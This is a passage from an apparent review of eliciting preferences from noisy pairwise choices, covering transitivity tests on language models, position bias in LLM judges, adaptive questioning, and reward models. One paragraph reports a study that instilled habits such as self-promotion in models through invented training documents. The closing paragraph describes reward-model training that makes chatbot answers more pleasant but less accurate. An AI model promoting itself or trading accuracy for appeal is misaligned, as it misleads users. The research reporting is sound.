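- In each set, measure how far the probability of choosing the top item over the bottom one falls short of the level that strong stochastic transitivity requires. For probabilities of 63%, 92% and 74%, where 74% is for top against bottom, the shortfall is 18 points.
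- Fit the best curve on which a wider gap in average wins never makes a choice less reliable, then use it to simulate 1,000 tables with the same number of answers.
- Compare the average shortfall in the real table with the shortfalls in the simulated ones.

In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was larger than noise around the fitted curve would produce. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

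Chawla and colleagues say the result rejects every random utility model, because they state that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true of the models they define, which have independent and identically distributed noise, but not of random utility models in general, as the example of the three dice showed. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail just because some items are noisier than others. Suppose an apple has an average utility of 2 with a standard deviation of 3, while a pear has an average of 1 and a plum an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With normal noise, the apple beats the pear 63% of the time, the pear beats the plum 92% of the time, and the apple beats the plum only 74% of the time. A single ranking therefore produces the probabilities in the example above.

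The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows this kind of variation, so the test doesn't refute it. Chawla and colleagues compared their alternative only with Bradley–Terry models. Their alternative is also a random utility model, because it draws a ranking at random on each occasion, which is one way for utilities to vary.

One of their controls is also flawed. To rule out effects of wording and order, they repeated the test within each wording and each order, and still found excess violations. But fixing the order means that the same item in each pair always comes first, so a bias towards first place systematically distorts the results. Suppose a model has Bradley–Terry noise, with the plum 1.5 above the apple and the apple 0.1 above the pear on the log-odds scale, and coming first adds 1. If the elicitor always lists the items in the order apple, pear, plum, the plum beats the apple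 62% of the time, the apple beats the pear 75%, and the plum beats the pear only 65%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although the model has one ranking and the same noise for every item. Averaging the two orders within each wording would have been a better control.

The violations also varied greatly in size. Within a fixed wording and order, the typical excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to more than 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. With this many answers, even a tiny departure from a single ranking is statistically significant.

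To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own weight and Bradley–Terry strengths. For each answer, the mixture draws one ordering. With some probability it then picks between the two options by coin toss, and otherwise it chooses according to that ordering's strengths. As in Condorcet's paradox, a single chooser can produce cycles by combining orderings that are each consistent. They suggest that training on text by millions of people may leave a language model with a "parliament of thoughts".

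To test the mixture, they removed all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ordering. It helped most with the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and populations.

The number of orderings is less certain. For the car dilemmas, the effective number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The limit was five, and in tests on artificial data the method worked well with up to four orderings but less well with five. In 4 of the 28 fits (DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B on jokes, Qwen 2.5 14B on the car dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives), the simulation used to estimate the mixture failed its convergence checks, so those estimates may not have settled. In another eight fits, the mixture collapsed to a single ordering, so it can't explain the violations in those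 tables.

Several orderings needn't mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations split into about three orderings, although only one ordering is correct. Two of them put Denver third of the 50 cities, and the largest ordering put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities. They interpret the car dilemmas as evidence of plural values, but the statistical pattern is the same, and the choices alone don't show which interpretation is right.

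Birnbaum's method of looking at which answers occur together in one round can't be used on a model that answers each question in a new conversation, with no memory of the others. The elicitor learns the probability for each pair but never sees two answers from the same draw, so a mixture of rankings and a mixture of cycles can produce identical data. Putting several pairs in one conversation would help, but it would let earlier answers influence later ones.

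### Reversing the order of the options

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested directly whether mixtures of rankings fit models' choices. They described violations of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. They used six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented each set in both orders, which gave 12 tables per model and 60 in all. They took the choice probabilities from the first token's scores, so the probabilities had no sampling error.

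In 36 of the 60 tables, the majority choices fitted a ranking. If coin tosses decided the choices, a table of seven options would fit a ranking only about once in 400 times, so the choices were far from arbitrary. But only eight tables had a majority of at least 90% in line with the ranking for every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 tables fitted any mixture of rankings.

The consistent tables were also unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical care as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other, and most of the other principles also moved to the opposite end of the ranking. A bias towards one position could produce this pattern. If the elicitor always presents options in the order of a fixed list, a chooser that always picks the first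 option will produce a perfect ranking that matches the list. If the elicitor reverses each pair, the same chooser will produce the opposite ranking, again without cycles. A transitivity test can't detect this bias, however many pairs it covers.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 tables. For four of the five models, the average fitted both a ranking and a mixture of rankings, and the four rankings were nearly the same. None of these rankings matched any of the individual tables that went into its average. None of Gemini's 12 tables fitted a mixture of rankings, but their average did.

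This may explain part of the disagreement with Chawla and colleagues, whose mixtures describe data pooled over wordings and orders. The two studies also used different models and tested mixtures differently. Predicting new answers better than a single ordering does is a much easier test than fitting every probability exactly. Wasson and colleagues also collected answers before the models did any reasoning, which probably made the choices less coherent, given the evidence from Ajayi and colleagues.

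Order also matters in practical tasks. Developers often use language models to judge other models' work. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models picked the better of two summaries, then picked again with the order reversed. Reversing the order changed the winner for 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Choosing at random would change the winner for 50% of the pairs on average.

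Elicitors usually respond by asking in both orders and averaging. If coming first adds the same amount to the log odds of every option, the average keeps the ranking but understates the strength of the preferences. With a first-place advantage of 1, an option whose true lead is 1 wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.8. *OSCAR* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the position effect along with each judge's sensitivity to quality. In its worked example, a judge's true sensitivity of 1 appears to be 0.53 if the elicitor leaves position out of the estimate.

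Averaging over both orders is more misleading when position alone determines the choice. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, the model preferred the same option in either order. They then added a deadline of between one and five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The model now chose by position, picking the larger sum about half the time. Averaged, these choices would look like indifference between a useful option and a useless one. Of 29 other models, only some of the leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

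Models choose more consistently when comparisons are simpler. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between assets that differed only in expected return and risk. The choices were transitive or very nearly so, and the models rejected assets that were worse in both respects. But moving an asset within the list, or adding a third that was clearly worse than another, changed how strongly a model favoured one asset over another. This changed the model's choice only when the two were close. The shift resembles the decoy effect in people, but here the elicitor can see it even when the choice stays the same.

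Changes of wording are harder to interpret, because a reworded question may be a different question. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used 20,000 choices from each of eight models to compare 200 films. When asked which film they preferred, the models tended to choose critics' favourites that had sold few tickets over commercial hits that critics had ignored. GPT-5.4 chose the critics' favourite 88% of the time. Asking which film the model would recommend to a general audience produced a different ranking. A person could give both rankings without contradiction, since a good recommendation depends on the audience's taste, but anyone using a table of choices still needs to know which ranking it contains. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in simple allocation games, but that changing the framing altered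 the models' choices.

Training can also change a model's preferences. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to give them particular habits, such as promoting themselves, and compared their preferences over 500 items before and after. In Qwen3-14B's fitted choices, the average share going to the favored option in a pair fell from 83% to 67%. A table therefore describes one version of a model and may not hold after further training, even training for another purpose.

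### From choices to behaviour

A table of a model's choices can be consistent and still be of little use for predicting what else the model will do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had the models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

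They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece of work was better without knowing the promised outcomes. In further comparisons, the two prompts differed in other ways.

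| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome | less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| urged to make an effort | not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| told it is "world-class" | told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference, although the interval doesn't rule out a small one. The models could have done better work, because they did when urged to. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as rewards in this setting. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

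The promised outcome can matter, though. In the last row of the table, the models did worse work when success would have funded something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes themselves instead of taking them from each model's ranking, and developers had probably trained the models to oppose those causes. The effect might reflect a strong dislike that choices would also reveal, or a trained response to harmful requests that is unrelated to a ranking. Eliciting each model's preferences over the same causes would help distinguish these explanations.

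Other behaviour does follow preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured models' preferences between entities and tested whether these affected other tasks when the models were not told to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusal patterns matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is close to choosing between the recipients, so it is the easiest of these behaviours to predict from a choice table.

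*Value Leakage* (2026) reports an effect further from the original choices. How long models persisted at a multi-step task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. This seems to conflict with the null result for writing quality. One possible reason is that a model chooses at each step whether to continue, but doesn't explicitly choose how well to write an essay.

Preferences can also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in standard one-off questions and strategic games. Every model seemed to care a great deal about the environment in the one-off questions but much less in the games, where the models also seemed to care less about their partner's payoff. An elicitor who had only the one-off answers would have expected more generous play.

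Such gaps can arise without a change in preferences, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. A model may rank saving a thousand lives very highly and still ignore a sponsor's promise to save them if nothing in the prompt makes the promise credible. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then estimate the costs that would best explain the decision given those probabilities. Zhou and Ackerman's competition would need a similar question about whether the model expected the sponsor to keep the promise.

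## Procedures for learning from few and noisy choices

An elicitor who studies people usually can't ask enough questions to fill a complete choice table, let alone repeat them enough to average out the errors. But the elicitor can choose each question based on earlier answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did with language models, and stop once further answers are unlikely to matter. Such procedures need assumptions about the chooser's possible preferences and error rate. When these assumptions are roughly right, a few dozen answers can replace hundreds, but wrong assumptions can make carefully chosen questions do worse than random ones.

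### Two questions, step by step

Suppose an elicitor wants to give someone an apple, a pear or a plum. A Bayesian elicitor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each utility function the person might have. In this example, the person might have any of three utility functions, each of which rates the fruits on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Candidate | Apple | Pear | Plum | Prior | After first answer | After second answer |
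|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple first | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| pear first | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| plum first | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The elicitor also needs a choice model. Suppose the person takes the better fruit 80% of the time, with independent errors.

Before the elicitor asks any questions, the apple's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2. The pear's is 6 and the plum's is 3.8. The person's favourite is worth 10 whichever candidate is right, so giving the apple now has an expected loss of 10 − 6.2 = 3.8. The elicitor decides to stop asking questions once the expected loss is below 2.

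The next step is to find the most informative pair. With a fixed error rate, this is the pair that splits the candidates' total probability most evenly. "Apple or plum" splits it exactly in half, because the first candidate, with probability 0.5, favours the apple, and the other two, which together also have probability 0.5, favour the plum. An answer that is equally likely to go either way carries one bit of information if it is always right, but this one carries only 0.28 bits because it may be wrong.

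The person takes the plum. The elicitor multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the chance of this answer under that candidate, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing each product by their total, 0.5, gives posterior probabilities of 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. The plum is now the best gift, with an expected utility of 6.08, but the expected loss has risen slightly, to 3.92. This can happen when an answer contradicts the elicitor's best guess. On average, though, a question can't raise the expected loss. If the person had taken the apple, the expected loss would have fallen to 1.52.

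The question "apple or pear" now splits the probability most evenly, 0.52 to 0.48. The person chooses the pear. The same calculation gives the "pear first" candidate a probability of 0.79 and the pear an expected utility of 8.4. The expected loss is 1.6, so the elicitor stops and gives the person a pear.

Averaging losses in this way assumes that 10 units of utility are worth the same under each candidate. Choices can't establish this, so the elicitor has to build it into the model.

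### Asking in order to act

"Apple or plum" was the most informative first question, but it wasn't the best one for choosing a gift.

| First question | Information | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| apple or plum | 0.28 bits | 2.72 |
| apple or pear | 0.24 bits | 2.04 |
| pear or plum | 0.18 bits | 3.24 |

The apple and the pear were almost equal in value as gifts, at 6.2 and 6, so an answer about those two was the most useful for choosing between them. It would have cut the expected loss by 1.76 on average. This also gives a more complete stopping rule, by which the question is worth asking if the time and effort of answering reduce the person's utility by less than 1.76.

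According to Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Bayesian procedures mostly choose questions by their expected value for the decision, then recommend the option with the highest expected utility. An elicitor who only has to recommend something can also ignore some options altogether. In their example, someone is choosing among three houses with these scores, where higher is better:

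| House | Rent | Location | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 12.7 | 5 | 3 |
| second | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| third | 10.5 | 3 | 2 |

If the person values a house by a weighted average of its scores, the third house can't be the best whatever the weights, so there is no need to ask about it.

Real procedures consider far more than three candidates. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) describes priors that cover a continuous range of utility functions and let an answer about one option inform the estimates for similar options. The basic method's computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as many answers take a thousand times as long, but faster approximations exist.

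A popular alternative, which needs no prior, is to rule out every utility function that contradicts an answer and recommend the option with the smallest worst-case loss under those that remain. This is fast, but a single wrong answer can rule out the chooser's real utility function. Escamocher and colleagues therefore sample many sets of weights, count how many answers each set contradicts, and keep those within a fixed distance of the lowest count. They aim to find an option that is best under all the remaining weights. Counting contradictions works here for the same reason as choosing the ranking with the fewest contradictions.

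### What noise costs

Ranking n options takes on the order of n log n questions when every answer is correct. Uriel Feige and colleagues proved in 1994 that noise doesn't change this rate if errors are independent and each answer is right with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed amount. Repeating each comparison until the majority answer is reliable would take more questions. A better procedure inserts options one at a time, keeps checking whether the new option is in the right part of the ranking, and goes back if it isn't.

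Noise still multiplies the number of questions needed. Twenty options have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, so identifying one takes about 61 bits. An answer with a 20% error rate provides at most 0.28 bits. At that rate, the elicitor needs at least about 220 questions to be nearly certain of the ranking, compared with 62 when there are no errors.

If the chooser repeats the same error every time a question is asked, even asking about every pair may not reveal the exact ranking. Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel showed in 2008 that, for n options, on the order of n log n questions can still produce a ranking that, with high probability, puts every option within about log n places of its correct position.

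These guarantees assume that no pair is too close to a tie. In 2019, Reinhard Heckel and colleagues dropped this assumption and scored each option by its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. In their method, the elicitor compares options with random rivals, calculates a margin of error for each score, and stops asking about an option once its place is clear. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions about an option grows as 1/gap², where the gap is the distance between its score and the nearest score the elicitor has to distinguish it from.

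Near-ties therefore account for most of the questions. Suppose 18 of 20 options have gaps of 0.1, while the other two are 0.01 apart. Each of those two needs a hundred times as many questions as any other option, so together they take 92% of the total. An elicitor who doesn't mind which of the two ranks higher can skip nearly all of those questions.

Heckel and colleagues proved that assumptions like the Bradley–Terry model reduce the number of choices needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as the choice probabilities aren't close to 0 or 1. This is true even though, for twenty options, the model replaces 190 unknown probabilities with twenty strengths. The elicitor still has to find out which of two nearly equal options is stronger, and knowing the formula doesn't make the answers much less noisy.

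### Options described by features

Knowing what the options have in common can reduce the number of questions much further. Suppose twenty wines differ only in sweetness and strength, and someone prefers wines that are closer to their ideal combination. At most 17,006 rankings are then possible, so the minimum number of questions given by the counting argument falls from 62 for arbitrary rankings to 15.

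Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak studied this kind of chooser in 2011. Their method goes through the pairs and skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. If the chooser makes no errors and all the possible rankings are equally likely, the method takes on the order of d log n questions on average to rank n options with d features. An elicitor who picks pairs at random would need to ask about almost all of them to learn the exact ranking.

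Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, explain why choosing the questions can matter so much. In their model, the chooser values an option by a weighted sum of its features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. From error-free answers to random pairs, an elicitor can efficiently learn to predict the answers to new pairs drawn the same way. But even unlimited answers to random pairs may not reveal the weights.

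Suppose the options are flats, and in every random pair one flat is both larger and cheaper. Someone who cares only about size and someone who cares only about price will give the same answers. The elicitor can predict every answer but can't tell from those answers which flat either person would choose if the larger one cost more.

An elicitor who can choose the pairs would offer that trade-off directly. They might first ask the person to choose between two flats, one a step larger and the other a step cheaper. If the person takes the larger flat, size has a weight of more than 1/2. The next question offers one step of size against three steps of price, which reveals whether the weight is above 3/4. Each answer halves the range of possible weights, as it did for lotteries. With m features, Ge and colleagues' method needs on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions to find the weights to within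 ε.

If answers are noisy, the method repeats each question and accepts the answer given in a clear majority of repetitions. If there is no clear majority, the two flats must be nearly equal in value, which shows that the weights are close to the dividing line the elicitor was testing.

Noise can make a pair informative even when one option is better on every attribute. Suppose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and one flat is better by one unit on size and two on price. Someone who cares only about size will choose it 73% of the time, and someone who cares only about price will choose it 88% of the time. With enough repetitions, an elicitor who knows the form of the noise can work out the weights from how often a person chooses the better flat, but one who is wrong about the noise will get the wrong weights.

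The advantage of choosing questions also depends on being able to create any pair of options. A landlord may have no flat three steps cheaper, and a text with exactly the right mixture of qualities may be hard to write.

### Finding the favourite

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) presents a procedure for finding only the best option. The person says how many times better one option is than another, which gives more information than a simple choice. After each answer, the procedure updates the ranking and asks the person to compare the top option with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet been compared with.

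In one example, someone compares seven drinks, which make 21 pairs. Six initial judgments put water first, but the probability that another drink was better could still have been as high as 35%. Two more judgments, in which water beat tea and beer by 3 to 1 each, lowered that upper limit to 5%. An elicitor willing to accept a 10% risk that another drink was better could stop after those eight judgments.

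They then tested the procedure on simulated choosers, 1,000 for each combination of noise level and number of options. With 15 options, the share of runs that found the best one was:

| Noise | 45 judgments | All 105 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| low | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| medium | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| high | 65.2% | 67.5% |

The last 60 judgments made little difference. With 30 judgments and medium noise, the procedure found the best option 68% of the time. A method designed to estimate all 15 values accurately found it 61% of the time, about the same as asking random questions. Questions about clearly inferior options improve the overall estimates but rarely change which option ranks first.

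Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also proposed a stopping rule for people who don't need the best option. The procedure stops when the probability of losing more than 5% of the best option's value is at most 10%, or when it reaches a maximum number of questions. In simulations with 11 and 15 options, between 28% and 70% of runs stopped before the maximum. Among these, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of runs. When the procedure started with a more optimistic guess about the noise, that figure rose to 17–18% in the noisiest settings, so the rule's reliability depends on its noise model.

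Even in the noisiest setting with 15 options, where 45 judgments missed the best option about a third of the time, the average loss under the stopping rule was only 3.6%, so most of the misses must have chosen an option nearly as good as the best. Heckel's results show why certainty about the best option takes so many judgments, but with losses this small, that certainty would often improve the choice only slightly.

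### Measuring a utility function despite errors

Sometimes the elicitor needs the utility function itself, for example to invest someone's money. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, assume that a chooser adds Gumbel noise to each lottery's expected utility, which leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. They then find the utility function and amount of noise that together make the observed answers most probable.

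They assume only that more money is better, that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before, and that utility never rises too steeply, without assuming a particular formula for utility. The best fit can then consist of straight lines between the sums of money in the questions, which makes it easy to compute.

With N sums of money and K suitable questions, the bound on the error has two parts, one proportional to 1/N and the other to √(N/K). Using more sums captures the shape of the curve better, but leaves fewer answers for estimating each point. The bound is smallest when N is proportional to the cube root of K, so halving it takes eight times as many questions.

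The questions must also vary enough to determine the utility of every sum. If the sums are £0, £20, £50 and £100, but every question offers £20 for certain or some chance of £100, no number of answers will determine the utility of £50. Chen and Liu therefore suggest working in rounds. Each round has enough different questions to determine the utility of every sum so far, followed by one question that introduces a new sum. Starting from three sums, ten rounds would take 75 questions.

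They report that the assumptions about the curve's shape made estimation more efficient in simulations. But the simulated chooser was so noisy that it would choose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people are about 75–85% consistent in risky choices, so the simulations are weak evidence of how many questions a real investor would have to answer.

### When choosing the questions backfires

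The gift-giver in the first example could have made a mistake without noticing. Someone who ranks the fruits plum, pear, apple would most likely give the same two answers, choosing the plum over the apple and the pear over the apple, but none of the three candidates has this ranking. Without having asked this person to choose between the pear and the plum, the gift-giver would give them a pear and calculate an expected loss of 1.6 from probabilities that leave out their actual ranking.

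Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, investigated such failures with simulated choosers because of evidence that people's moral choices, such as who should receive a kidney, can be unstable. Most of their choosers valued each case by a weighted sum of its features and answered up to 50 questions. The elicitor picked pairs at random or used one of two adaptive methods. One asked about pairs whose answers were hardest to predict, and the other used a Bayesian method to look for the most informative pair.

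Some choosers changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Until then, both adaptive methods predicted new choices better than random questioning did. With five features, the Bayesian method usually outperformed random questioning again within about 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a late change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Their new questions still depended on answers that reflected the old weights.

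Adaptive questioning also helped less when the elicitor's model of the chooser was wrong. Some choosers followed if–then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 whatever their exact age, while the elicitor assumed they used a weighted sum of features. Adaptive questioning then did no better than random questioning when there were few features, and only slightly better when there were many. Its advantage also shrank when choosers used features that the elicitor couldn't observe.

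The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method still performed best at high noise levels when choosers had fixed weights but made errors in comparing the totals, whereas adaptive questioning had almost no advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. An elicitor may not know in advance which kind of noise will occur.

Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers and allowing for more complicated preferences. These changes help most if the elicitor already suspects the problem. A more general precaution is to include some random pairs and test the model's predictions on them, because questions chosen using the model may never expose its mistakes.

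A more realistic choice model can also help. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues note that a standard Bradley–Terry model can't explain decoy effects. If adding a worse version of a trip to London makes people choose London more often, the model can only fit this by estimating that they value London more. De Peuter and colleagues instead assume that people combine a noisy impression of each option's value with noisy comparisons of its features. Versions of their model predicted choices better than Bradley–Terry in all four datasets tested, which covered hotels, cars, rental properties and voting districts. For cars, though, a simpler model whose feature weights depend on the other options did best. Better prediction also doesn't prove that the fitted utilities reflect what people want.

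### Reward models

Chatbot developers use similar methods on a much larger scale. People compare pairs of answers and choose one from each pair. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts, often by the Bradley–Terry formula, which answer people choose. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually pools many people's choices into one score for each answer.

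In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when the data leave out something that affects the choices, such as who is choosing, these pooled scores rank answers by their average share of wins against the alternatives. They called such missing factors hidden context.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, and the reward model puts B first, although most people like A best. If the developers leave C out of the comparisons, the model puts A first. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other answers people see. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement.

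Pooled choices can also hide how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 1 unit, so B is better on average by 0.34 units. If everyone always chooses the option they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Noise can help by making weak preferences count for less. If the first group chooses A only 62% of the time because its preference is weak, while the second group chooses B 99% of the time, B wins 62% of the comparisons.

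Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang generalized this result in 2025. They compared the best average utility a chatbot could achieve with the average utility it achieves after learning from pooled comparisons. Even with the best possible learning method, the worst-case ratio of the first to the second grows in proportion to how closely people's choices follow their utilities. With standard reward-model training, the ratio can be about twice as large, or much larger, depending on which pairs people compare.

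Hidden context could also explain some of the cyclic structure Xing found in votes on chatbots' answers, but so could uneven attention.

A reward model can also predict most comparisons well and still be a poor guide for training. If one answer in nearly every pair is both more accurate and more pleasant to read, the choices reveal little about how people would trade accuracy against style, just as flats that were both larger and cheaper revealed nothing about the weights. Training a chatbot to score highly on that model can then make its answers slightly more pleasant to read but much less accurate. Developers can reduce this risk by asking people to compare answers from the partly trained chatbot, including pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other reads better.
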